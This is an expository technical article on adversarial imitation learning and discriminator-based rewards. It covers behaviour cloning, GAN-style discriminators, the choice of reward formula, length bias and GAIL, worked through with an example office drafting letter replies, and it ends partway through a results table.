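# Discriminator-based rewards that separate human from generated outputs

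## Demonstrations, policies and a classifier in place of a reward

A discriminator-based reward is a training signal that comes from a classifier instead of a hand-written score or a human rating. The method requires demonstrations, which are outputs or sequences of actions from a human or other expert that the model should learn to imitate. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to distinguish these demonstrations from the model's own outputs. The model's reward for an output increases with the probability the discriminator assigns to that output being a demonstration. Training the model and discriminator in alternation is called adversarial imitation learning. Researchers developed it on simulated robots in the 2010s and applied it to large language models in 2025 and 2026.

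Demonstrations are appealing because people can often do a task well even when they can't write a formula to score it. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point to ALVINN, a self-driving system of the late 1980s that learned by mimicking human drivers because good driving is so hard to put into a formula. Helpfulness in a chatbot is hard to define for the same reason. For example, an office that answers letters from the public might have five thousand good replies on file and want a language model to draft new ones. Nobody there could write a program that scores a draft's quality fairly, but the office can use its existing replies as demonstrations.

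### States, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. Its vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of step-by-step decisions. A state is the situation at one step, and an action is a move available in that state. The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible action in each state. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions. The reward is a number attached to an action or to a complete trajectory, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted.

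A language model fits this scheme well. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In Sun and van der Schaar's example, the state is "The color of the sky" and the policy picks "is". The new state is "The color of the sky is", and the policy then picks "blue". A reply of 300 tokens is a trajectory of 300 actions. The next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, so the learning algorithm doesn't have to discover how actions change the state. A robot's next state depends on physics that the algorithm usually doesn't know, and trial and error can break a real robot. Producing a thousand trial drafts with a language model takes only computation.

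Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision process whose reward function is missing, so someone has to build one from data.

Demonstrations are one source of such data, and they need not come from people. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists a human with a joystick, a scripted controller and an already trained policy as possible experts. The field began by imitating humans, as *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes, and it now counts any proficient agent as an expert. If the demonstrations come from a larger language model, the model trained on them will learn to resemble that larger model, and will resemble human writers only as far as the larger model does.

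### Copying the demonstrations directly

The simplest thing to do with demonstrations is behaviour cloning. It treats each pair of a state $s$ and the expert's action $a$ as a worked example, and trains the policy $\pi$ to give the expert's action a high probability:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{demonstrations}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

For text, this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model learns to predict each token of a clerk's reply, given the incoming letter and the clerk's words up to that point.

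Every state in this training comes from the demonstrator, but once the model is in use, the states come from its own earlier choices. Suppose it is answering a complaint about a late refund and writes, wrongly, that the refund went out on Monday. None of the demonstrated replies continues from that false sentence, so the model has had no practice at what to write next, and its next sentence will probably build on the error. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) makes this argument about web-browsing agents that clone a teacher model's trajectories.

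*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. A policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states can make up to $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes, on average, when it runs for $T$ steps on its own. The bound grows with the square of $T$ because the policy can err at any of $T$ steps, and each error can lead to mistakes on up to $T$ later steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the bound allows 10 mistakes. If errors didn't lead to further errors, the expected number would be 0.1.

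In their remedy, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with these answers added to the data. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to $T$, provided the expert can recover quickly from a mistake. DAgger beat plain cloning in a racing game with a human demonstrator and in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning algorithm. However, it needs an expert to be available throughout training. The clerks would have to supply the next word for thousands of half-written letters that already contained small mistakes.

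Errors may compound less in practice than the bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the number of demonstrations required need not grow with the length of the task. Their proof assumes the logarithmic loss shown above, a total reward that stays within a fixed range, and a class of policies that contains the expert and uses the same parameters at every step. They also ran experiments on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with policies trained by reinforcement learning as the demonstrators. The clone's shortfall did not grow as the episodes got longer.

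The most important assumption is that the learner can represent the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped it in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and found that error can again depend on sequence length. Measured against the best model the learner could have become, the error of next-token prediction can grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence, and no training objective that adds up losses token by token avoids this. A statistical method can avoid it, but requires a min-max search, in which one quantity is pushed down while an opposing one is pushed up, and Rohatgi and colleagues judge it impractical. Compounding error is therefore mainly a worry where the learner is too weak to represent its demonstrator, as when a small language model copies a large one or a model of limited capacity trains on the whole range of human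 writing.

### Inferring a reward from the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy on that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe cloning as learning how the expert acts and inverse reinforcement learning as learning why.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem and its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. The ambiguity may matter little if the goal is only competent imitation. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*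 (2004), Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm can produce a policy that performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward.

According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most of these algorithms repeat two coupled steps. Broadly, one adjusts the reward and the other adjusts the policy. The policy learns by acting, so unlike in cloning, it trains on the states its own choices lead to. A fixed set of demonstrations is enough, so the expert isn't needed during training. Adversarial imitation learning belongs to this family and uses a classifier as the reward.

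### The adversarial game and the policy update

The classifier comes from work on generating images. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into, say, a picture of a face. The discriminator receives a picture, which may be a real photograph or the generator's work, and outputs $D$, the probability that it is real. The discriminator trains to maximise

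$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\log(1-D)]$$

while the generator trains to make the same quantity small. In the ideal end state the generated pictures have exactly the distribution of the photographs, and the discriminator can do no better than $D = 1/2$ on every picture. Adversarial imitation learning keeps this objective for the discriminator. As *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) sets it out, the expert's states and actions take the place of the photographs and the policy takes the place of the generator.

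A picture consists of continuous numbers, so calculus can trace how a small change in each pixel would alter $D$, and the generator can adjust accordingly. This method does not carry over to text, because a word such as "Monday" cannot be changed by a small amount. It usually does not carry over to robots either, because the algorithm cannot differentiate through the physics of a robot's surroundings. In both cases, the policy instead learns by reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's score as the reward.

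The policy is usually trained with a policy gradient, which samples outputs, computes a reward for each, and makes high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward ones less probable. REINFORCE, the basic version, weights the gradient of each output's log-probability by its reward, commonly after subtracting an average so that only outputs with above-average rewards become more probable. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) also limits how far a single update can move the policy, which steadies training, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each by comparing its reward with the others'.

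Any learned reward has errors, and a policy that trains on it hard enough drifts towards outputs that the reward overrates. A common safeguard is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, often the SFT model. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the output, training maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

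where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of straying. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, programs estimate the penalty token by token from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Not everyone uses it: *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent language-model training leaves it out.

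### The training loop

The office would probably start with SFT on the letters in the cabinet, so that the first drafts are at least recognisable as letters. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. The policy drafts replies to a batch of letters, say 500 of them.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixed pile. The clerks' replies carry the label 1 and the drafts carry the label 0.
3. The discriminator scores each draft, and a formula turns the score into a reward.
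4. A policy-gradient update makes high-scoring drafts more probable, with or without a KL penalty.
5. The changed policy drafts a new batch, and the cycle starts again.

Early in training, the drafts might all open with "I hope this letter finds you well", which no clerk ever wrote. The discriminator soon learns to tell the drafts from the clerks' letters by that phrase alone. Drafts without it get a higher reward, so the phrase disappears. The discriminator then has to use another difference. Perhaps the clerks always quote the file number and the drafts seldom do. Drafts that quote it now get a higher reward, so more of them begin to. This continues until the discriminator finds no more differences or someone stops the run.

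Santana illustrates the cycle with example scores. The expert's trajectory scores 0.9 and the learner's scores 0.3. After a policy update, the learner's new trajectory scores 0.7. The discriminator then retrains, and this score falls to 0.5, although the learner's behaviour has not changed. Such a shifting reward is unusual in reinforcement learning, where the scoring rules of chess or an Atari game stay the same throughout training.

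The drafts in the loop are on-policy, meaning they come from the current policy and not from a fixed dataset, so the model gets practice with its own mistakes. Unlike DAgger, the loop provides only a score, not what a clerk would have written next, so the model has to find better wording by trial and error.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) applies the same scheme to question answering. The policy reasons before it answers, and a second language model, the critic, reasons about which answer is the expert's and which is the policy's. Both models train by reinforcement learning. The method does not use a verifier, meaning a program or rule that checks whether an answer is correct.

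### Where an output came from, and whether it is good

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most familiar way to learn a reward for language models, people see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model $r$ then learns to predict their choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula. This formula gives the probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ as $\sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In standard RLHF, as Sun and van der Schaar describe it, the reward model is then frozen while the policy trains against it.

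The policy is trained in nearly the same way in both set-ups. A neural network assigns each output a number, and a policy gradient uses that number to update the policy. The difference is that each label in the preference data records a person's opinion about quality, while each label in the discriminator's data records only whether the letter came from the office's files or from the policy. The office judged quality only when it decided whose letters to file.

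Which kind of data takes less human effort depends on whether demonstrations already exist. Sun and van der Schaar observe that people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one, so a team without demonstrations would do better to collect preferences. If the team already has demonstrations, training a discriminator takes no further human effort. The discriminator can be retrained on the model's new outputs every round, because they can be labeled automatically as generated. A preference model would need people to compare the new outputs to stay up to date.

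However, the labels reflect where a letter came from, not how good it is. A clerk's careless reply still counts as a demonstration, and a generated draft that is better than everything in the cabinet is still labeled 0. The discriminator can also use any regular difference between the two piles, even one unrelated to the quality of the letters. If the office changed its telephone number last year and most of the cabinet is older than that, the old number is evidence that a letter is genuine, and the policy will earn reward for printing it.

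## How a classifier's output becomes a reward

The training loop above needs a formula to turn the discriminator's score into a reward. Researchers use several, and the choice affects what the policy learns. The formulas are easier to compare once we know what score a perfect discriminator would give.

### The best possible discriminator

Fix one prompt. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability that a demonstration for that prompt is the output $y$, and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy writes $y$. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of both. For each output $y$, its choice of $D(y)$ contributes

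$$\rho(y)\log D(y) + \pi(y)\log\big(1-D(y)\big)$$

to the objective it maximises. Suppose the discriminator is flexible enough to set $D(y)$ separately for every output. Each term then reaches its maximum where its derivative is zero, which means $\rho/D = \pi/(1-D)$. Solving for $D$ gives

$$D^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(y)+\pi(y)}$$

This is the first result that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved about the adversarial game.

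The formula amounts to counting replies. Suppose a letter has only two possible replies. Reply A quotes the file number and reply B does not. The clerks send A 80% of the time, so $\rho = (0.8, 0.2)$, and the policy sends it 20% of the time, so $\pi = (0.2, 0.8)$. A pile of 1,000 clerks' replies and 1,000 drafts then holds 800 copies of A from the clerks and 200 from the policy. If we draw a reply at random from the pile, the chance that a clerk wrote it is 0.8 if it is A and 0.2 if it is B, so $D^* = (0.8, 0.2)$.

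Dividing $D^*$ by $1-D^*$ cancels the denominators and leaves $\rho/\pi$. The logarithm of these odds is therefore

$$h(y) = \log\frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)} = \log\frac{\rho(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The density ratio $\rho/\pi$ is how many times as likely an output is under the demonstrations as under the policy. With natural logarithms, $h$ is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ for A and $-1.39$ for B. A classifier can estimate the ratio from samples alone, even though nobody can write down the probability that a clerk would send a particular letter. The same derivation works for robots, with state-action pairs in place of replies.

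A real letter has far more than two possible replies, and the same reply rarely appears twice, so the discriminator can't count copies. It has to estimate the ratio from features that many letters share. The results below on what each reward achieves are exact only for a perfect discriminator.

### Four rewards from the same score

The table applies four common formulas to the two replies. The last column gives the quantity that a small policy update reduces with the discriminator fixed. In that column, $m$ is the average of $\rho$ and $\pi$, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of KL(ρ‖m) and KL(π‖m).

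| Reward | Reply A | Reply B | Average under π | An update reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.33 | KL(π‖ρ) − 2 JSD |
| −log(1 − D) | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 2 JSD |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.39 | −1.39 | −0.83 | KL(π‖ρ) |
| D | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 | KL(ρ‖m) |

All four rewards are higher for A than for B, so they all move the policy towards the clerks' habit of quoting the file number. They differ in sign, range and the size of the gap between A and B, which is 2.77 for the log-odds and 0.60 for $D$.

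Papers name these rewards inconsistently. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, attribute $-\log(1-D)$ to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), and they warn that the original GAIL paper uses $D$ for the probability that an action is *not* the expert's. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, write GAIL's reward as $\log D$. Papers usually call the log-odds the AIRL reward, after adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.

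### What each reward brings closer

The log-odds are the simplest case. Their average over the policy's own outputs is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\rho(y)}{\pi(y)} = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

In the example, the average reward is $0.2 \times 1.39 - 0.8 \times 1.39 \approx -0.83$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the policy can reach the maximum average reward of zero only by matching the demonstrations.

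The other rewards are more complicated because changing the policy changes both its outputs and the perfect discriminator that scores them. A policy update accounts only for the change in outputs, since the discriminator stays fixed during the update. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, derived the direction of such an update for the first three rewards in the table. With $-\log(1-D)$, the update reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $\log D$, it reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho)$ minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They point out that the second term has the wrong sign, since on its own it would push the distributions apart. The combination is still zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise.

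*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) analysed $D$ itself. With a perfect discriminator, its average is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\Delta$, where $\Delta = \sum_y (\rho-\pi)^2/(\rho+\pi)$ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.72, which gives the average of 0.32 in the table. With the discriminator fixed, the update reduces a slightly different quantity, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|m)$. Both are smallest when the policy matches the demonstrations.

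If a reward rises steadily with the density ratio, as all four of these do, a small update against a perfect, fixed discriminator reduces some f-divergence, one of a large family of measures of the gap between two distributions. Which f-divergence it reduces matters when the policy can't match the demonstrations exactly. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho)$ is large when the policy writes things that the demonstrators almost never would, but omissions add little to it. Leaving out things that the demonstrators do makes $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$ large instead.

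Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed the reward $-h\,e^{h}$, which they named FAIRL, for the second kind of KL. Its average is $-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$, but it does not rise steadily with the density ratio. In the example, it gives A a reward of $-5.55$ and B a reward of $0.35$, so an update with the discriminator fixed would make B even more common, although the policy already overuses it. In experiments by Orsini and colleagues, FAIRL did much worse than the other rewards. They suspect the exponential term caused this, because it can become very large.

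### The case for using D itself

Damani and colleagues combine the discriminator with a verifier. Their reward is $D$ if the output passes the verifier and zero if it fails. In one of their tasks, the policy repairs faulty programs, the verifier runs unit tests, and the demonstrations are repairs by human programmers.

With this design, a repair that fails its tests gets zero reward, so one that passes must get a positive reward. Under the log-odds, a repair that passes but looks machine-written, with $D = 0.2$, would get $-1.39$, and the policy would learn to fail the tests. Damani and colleagues also want a bounded reward, since rare, very large rewards make policy-gradient updates erratic. They considered $-\log(1-D)$ and the square root of the odds, which are positive but have no upper limit, whereas $D$ stays between 0 and 1. All their experiments use $D$, so their case for it over the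 alternatives is mathematical rather than experimental.

A bounded reward such as $D$ barely separates poor drafts when the discriminator is confident. A draft with $D = 0.01$ is about ten times as likely to be a demonstration as one with $D = 0.001$, but their rewards differ by only 0.009 under $D$, compared with 2.3 under $\log D$. Goodfellow and colleagues had this problem early in training, when the discriminator easily rejects everything the generator makes, so they switched from minimising $\log(1-D)$ to maximising $\log D$ to get a stronger signal. GRPO in its usual form enlarges small differences again by dividing by the spread of rewards within each group of answers, but Damani and colleagues leave that division out.

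### The sign of the reward and the length of the output

A robot usually gets a reward at every step, and the rewards add up. If every reward is positive, a longer episode earns more, whatever the robot does. If every reward is negative, the robot does best by ending the episode quickly. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified this bias and showed how it can make imitation fail.

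Their smallest example has a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the midpoint and then to the goal. A second policy goes to the midpoint, back to the start, to the midpoint again and then to the goal. Half of the expert's moves are "start to midpoint" and half are "midpoint to goal". Half of the looping policy's moves are "start to midpoint", a quarter are "midpoint to goal" and a quarter are the move back. The perfect discriminator therefore gives $D = 1/2$ to the first move, $2/3$ to the final move and 0 to the move back. Under $-\log(1-D)$ the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With later rewards discounted by 1% per step, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44. The discriminator correctly identifies the move back as something the expert never does, but this reward can't be negative, so the policy gains by going back and collecting the first reward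 twice.

The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues tested GAIL's reward on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, but replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5. Every step then earned 0.69, regardless of the demonstrations. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behaviour cloning, because staying upright is most of the task. On two robot-arm tasks where the aim was to finish quickly, $-\log(1-D)$ failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations given by people in virtual reality.

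Log-odds rewards can be positive or negative. Early in training, though, the discriminator easily recognises the policy's actions, so most rewards are negative and the policy learns to end episodes early.

To keep a policy from stopping too soon or looping, Kostrikov and colleagues treat the time after an episode ends as a state of its own, called an absorbing state, and let the discriminator score it too. A policy that stops too soon spends more time in this state than the expert does, so the discriminator gives the state a low score. The score rises if the policy loops and reaches the state too rarely. The reward for stopping therefore depends on when the expert stops.

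Orsini and colleagues tested the absorbing-state remedy in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents on ten tasks. Without the absorbing state, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards on tasks where episodes vary in length. Adding the state removed this advantage. Log-odds then did best on every task with demonstrations from a trained policy, while $-\log(1-D)$ did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations. Since most research in this area uses demonstrations from trained policies, its recommendations may not carry over to human ones.

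If a discriminator scored every token of a reply and the scores were added up, positive rewards would make replies longer and negative ones would make them shorter. At 0.69 per token, a 300-token reply would earn 208 and a 100-token reply only 69. Recent language-model methods mostly avoid this by giving one score to the whole reply. GRPO also subtracts the average score of the replies to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every reply's score changes nothing. This subtraction would not remove the length bias from summed token scores, because longer replies would still have higher totals.

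Length can still drift because the discriminator can use it to tell human text from generated text. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator full stories to compare with human ones, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. A different reward formula would not have prevented this, since every formula in the table gives a higher reward to text that the discriminator rates as more likely to be a demonstration.

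### Scoring pairs instead of single outputs

A discriminator can learn to score a demonstration higher than a draft for the same prompt, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer about each output separately. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a discriminator this way, with GPT-5-Chat responses as the demonstrations. They use the Bradley–Terry loss from RLHF, with the demonstration as the preferred output and the draft as the rejected one. They then use the discriminator's score $r$ directly as the reward.

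A perfect pairwise discriminator learns the same thing as a perfect classifier. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved that its score is

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\rho(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the prompt. For the two replies, the score of A exceeds that of B by $\log 16 \approx 2.77$, the same gap as for the log-odds. Counting confirms it. A clerk's A meets a drafted B in $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of pairs, and a clerk's B meets a drafted A in $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$, so the odds that A is the demonstration are 16 to 1.

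The unknown $c(x)$ doesn't matter under GRPO, because it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. But it leaves the score without a natural zero, so a team could not simply multiply the score by a verifier's output, as Damani and colleagues do with $D$.

If both kinds of discriminator learn the same ratio, any difference between them must come from training. Ye and colleagues compared the two losses on a student model with 3 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the judge. The pairwise loss scored 48.9 on prompts like those in training and 47.9 on other test sets, while the yes/no loss scored 47.9 and 46.4. Supervised fine-tuning on the same GPT-5-Chat responses scored 47.5 and 46.2, so most of the gain from adversarial training in this comparison depended on the pairwise loss.

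### Searching for a better formula

The formulas so far come from theory or habit. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to search for a better one. Each candidate is a short piece of code that turns the discriminator's log-odds into a reward. The search started from $-\log(1-D)$, $\log D$, the log-odds and FAIRL. In each round, GPT-4.1-mini received pairs of existing formulas with their results and wrote a new formula from each pair. The researchers trained policies with every new formula and kept the ten best.

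They judged a formula by the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The search tested 200 candidates in three hours on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning as the demonstrator. The winner was

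$$r(h) = 0.5\cdot\sigma(h)\cdot\big(\tanh(h)+1\big)$$

Since $\sigma(h)$ is $D$ and $0.5(\tanh(h)+1)$ equals $\sigma(2h)$, the formula multiplies $D$ by a steeper version of itself. In the two-reply example, it gives A and B rewards of 0.75 and 0.01, compared with 0.80 and 0.20 from $D$ alone.

On Space Invaders, the new formula cut the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the game score by 12.5% compared with $-\log(1-D)$, the best of the four starting formulas. It also beat all four on two other games. On five simulated-robot tasks it had the best average, although the log-odds had a slightly better median. The advantage was less reliable when Chirra and colleagues changed how they kept the discriminator from overfitting. The new formula beat $-\log(1-D)$ under three of those five settings.

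Their explanation is that $-\log(1-D)$ gives poor actions too much reward. During training, most of the policy's actions had log density ratios between $-1$ and 0, with a tail down to about $-2$, where behaviour was close to random. At $-2$, $-\log(1-D)$ still gives 18% of the reward it gives to an action that is equally common in both distributions, while the new formula gives less than 1%. A test of the new formula's two factors on Space Invaders supports this explanation. The full formula did best, the steeper factor alone came second, and $D$ alone came last. This is some evidence against using $D$ as a reward, though the game had no verifier and, unlike the design of Damani and colleagues, didn't need positive rewards.

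Chirra and colleagues list as a limitation that their formula corresponds to no valid f-divergence and so has no theoretical guarantee. This seems too pessimistic. The formula rises steadily with the density ratio, so by the rule given earlier, a small update against a perfect discriminator reduces an f-divergence. It remains uncertain how far results from small games and simulated robots apply to text.

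### A reward that moves with the policy

Every reward in this section is a function of $\rho/\pi$, so it depends on the policy as much as on the demonstrations. The log-odds of the two replies show what happens as the policy learns to send A more often, if the discriminator keeps up:

| Policy's share of A | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 0.47 | −0.92 |
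| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.12 | 0.69 |

Reply A and the clerks' habits are the same in every row, so A's reward falls only because the policy sends it more often. At 90%, the policy sends A more often than the clerks do, so B gets a higher reward, even if every customer would rather have the file number. A high reward therefore means that an output is rarer in the policy's writing than in the demonstrations. Ma and colleagues conclude that changing which of the policy's outputs the discriminator trains on changes the reward.

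Once the policy matches the demonstrations, $D$ is $1/2$ for every output, so every output gets the same reward. With no differences in reward, GRPO stops changing the policy, which is what imitation requires. But the discriminator from the end of a perfectly successful run gives good and bad letters the same score. *f-IRL* (2020) gives this as the reason why GAIL and similar methods do not recover a reward function. An office that wanted to rank next year's drafts would need a different scorer. A discriminator saved from earlier in the run would not work either, because it learned to separate the clerks' letters from an earlier policy's drafts.

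## Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL)

A robot's action affects every state it reaches afterwards, so imitating an expert involves more than matching single outputs. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained the discriminator to compare how often the expert and the policy reach each state and take each action there. Most later adversarial imitation learning builds on their method, GAIL.

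### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy counts its visits to each state-action pair, with later visits discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

In the earlier example with a start, a midpoint and a goal, let $\gamma = 0.9$. The expert moves from the start to the midpoint at step 0, which counts 1, and from the midpoint to the goal at step 1, which counts 0.9. The looping policy moves from the start to the midpoint twice, at steps 0 and 2, for a total of 1.81. Its move back to the start at step 1 counts 0.9, and its move to the goal at step 3 counts 0.73.

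A policy's expected total reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that pair:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward under any reward function of states and actions, including one the expert followed but nobody wrote down. If the measures differ, the expected rewards differ by at most the largest absolute reward times the sum of the absolute differences in the counts. The guarantee doesn't cover a reward for visiting rooms in a certain order, unless the state records which rooms the robot has visited.

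Each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy, because dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by its sum over actions gives $\pi(a\mid s)$. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) multiplies the measure by $1-\gamma$ so that it sums to 1, which makes it a probability distribution, like the distributions over replies in the previous section.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to a classifier

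Ho and Ermon start from inverse reinforcement learning and work with a cost $c(s,a)$, the negative of a reward. They look for a cost function under which the expert does better than any other policy:

$$\max_c\ \Big(\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-H(\pi)\Big)-\mathbb{E}_{E}[c]-\psi(c)$$

Here $E$ stands for the expert, and $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are. The inner minimum finds the best policy for a given cost function. The outer maximum then finds a cost function that gives even this policy a high cost compared with the expert. The term $\psi(c)$ is a convex penalty on the cost function. Without it, a flexible cost function would overfit a small set of demonstrations.

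Both expected costs are sums over occupancy measures. The whole expression is convex in the policy's measure and concave in the cost, so a minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places:

$$\min_\pi\ -H(\pi)+\max_c\Big[\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a)-\psi(c)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the convex conjugate of $\psi$, $\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)$, which measures the gap between the two occupancy measures. Recovering a cost function and then training a policy on it is therefore equivalent to matching the expert's occupancy measure, and the two problems are duals.

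$\psi$ determines how the gap is measured. With a constant $\psi$, the cost function can assign an unlimited penalty to any mismatch, so the policy has to match the expert exactly. With a finite set of demonstrations, this rules out every state-action pair that the demonstrations lack. If $\psi$ allows only cost functions that are weighted sums of hand-picked features, the result is an older algorithm such as Abbeel and Ng's. These algorithms scale to large problems but can fail to imitate the expert if the features miss something important.

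GAIL's penalty allows any negative cost function and averages $g(c)=-c-\log(1-e^{c})$ over the demonstrations. To see where this leads, write the cost as $c=\log(1-D)$, with $D$ between 0 and 1. The penalty becomes $-\log(1-D)-\log D$, the terms $\rho_E\log(1-D)$ cancel, and the inner maximum turns into

$$\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{E}[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D)]$$

This is the GAN discriminator's objective, so training a classifier finds the best cost function. With normalised occupancy measures and an optimal classifier, the objective equals $2\,\mathrm{JSD}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)-\log 4$. The policy therefore minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its occupancy measure and the expert's, minus an entropy bonus with adjustable weight $\lambda$.

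### The algorithm

Earlier inverse reinforcement learning often solved a complete reinforcement learning problem for each new cost function. GAIL instead alternates single steps.

1. Take the demonstrations, and give the policy and the discriminator random starting weights.
2. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
3. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, raising $D$ on the expert's state-action pairs and lowering it on the policy's.
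4. Give each recorded pair the reward $-\log(1-D)$, and credit each action with its own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow it.
5. Update the policy with one step of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy gradient that limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Add the entropy bonus if $\lambda$ is above zero.
6. Return to step 2.

Because of the credit in step 4, an action that leads back to familiar states can score well even if the expert never took it.

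Ho and Ermon label the expert 0 and the policy 1, so their cost is $\log D$. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) restates their loss with the expert labelled 1, and many later papers do the same. Combining one paper's labels with a reward formula written for the opposite labels will train the policy to be as unlike the expert as possible. The sign can even vary within a paper. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025), on a costumed humanoid robot, gives its discriminator reward as $\log D$ in the text and $-\log D$ in its list of rewards.

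### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a three-dimensional humanoid run. The experts were policies they had trained with TRPO on each task's true reward. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table shows average scores on six of the tasks, where higher is better.

| Task | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | Expert |
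|---|---|---|---|---|
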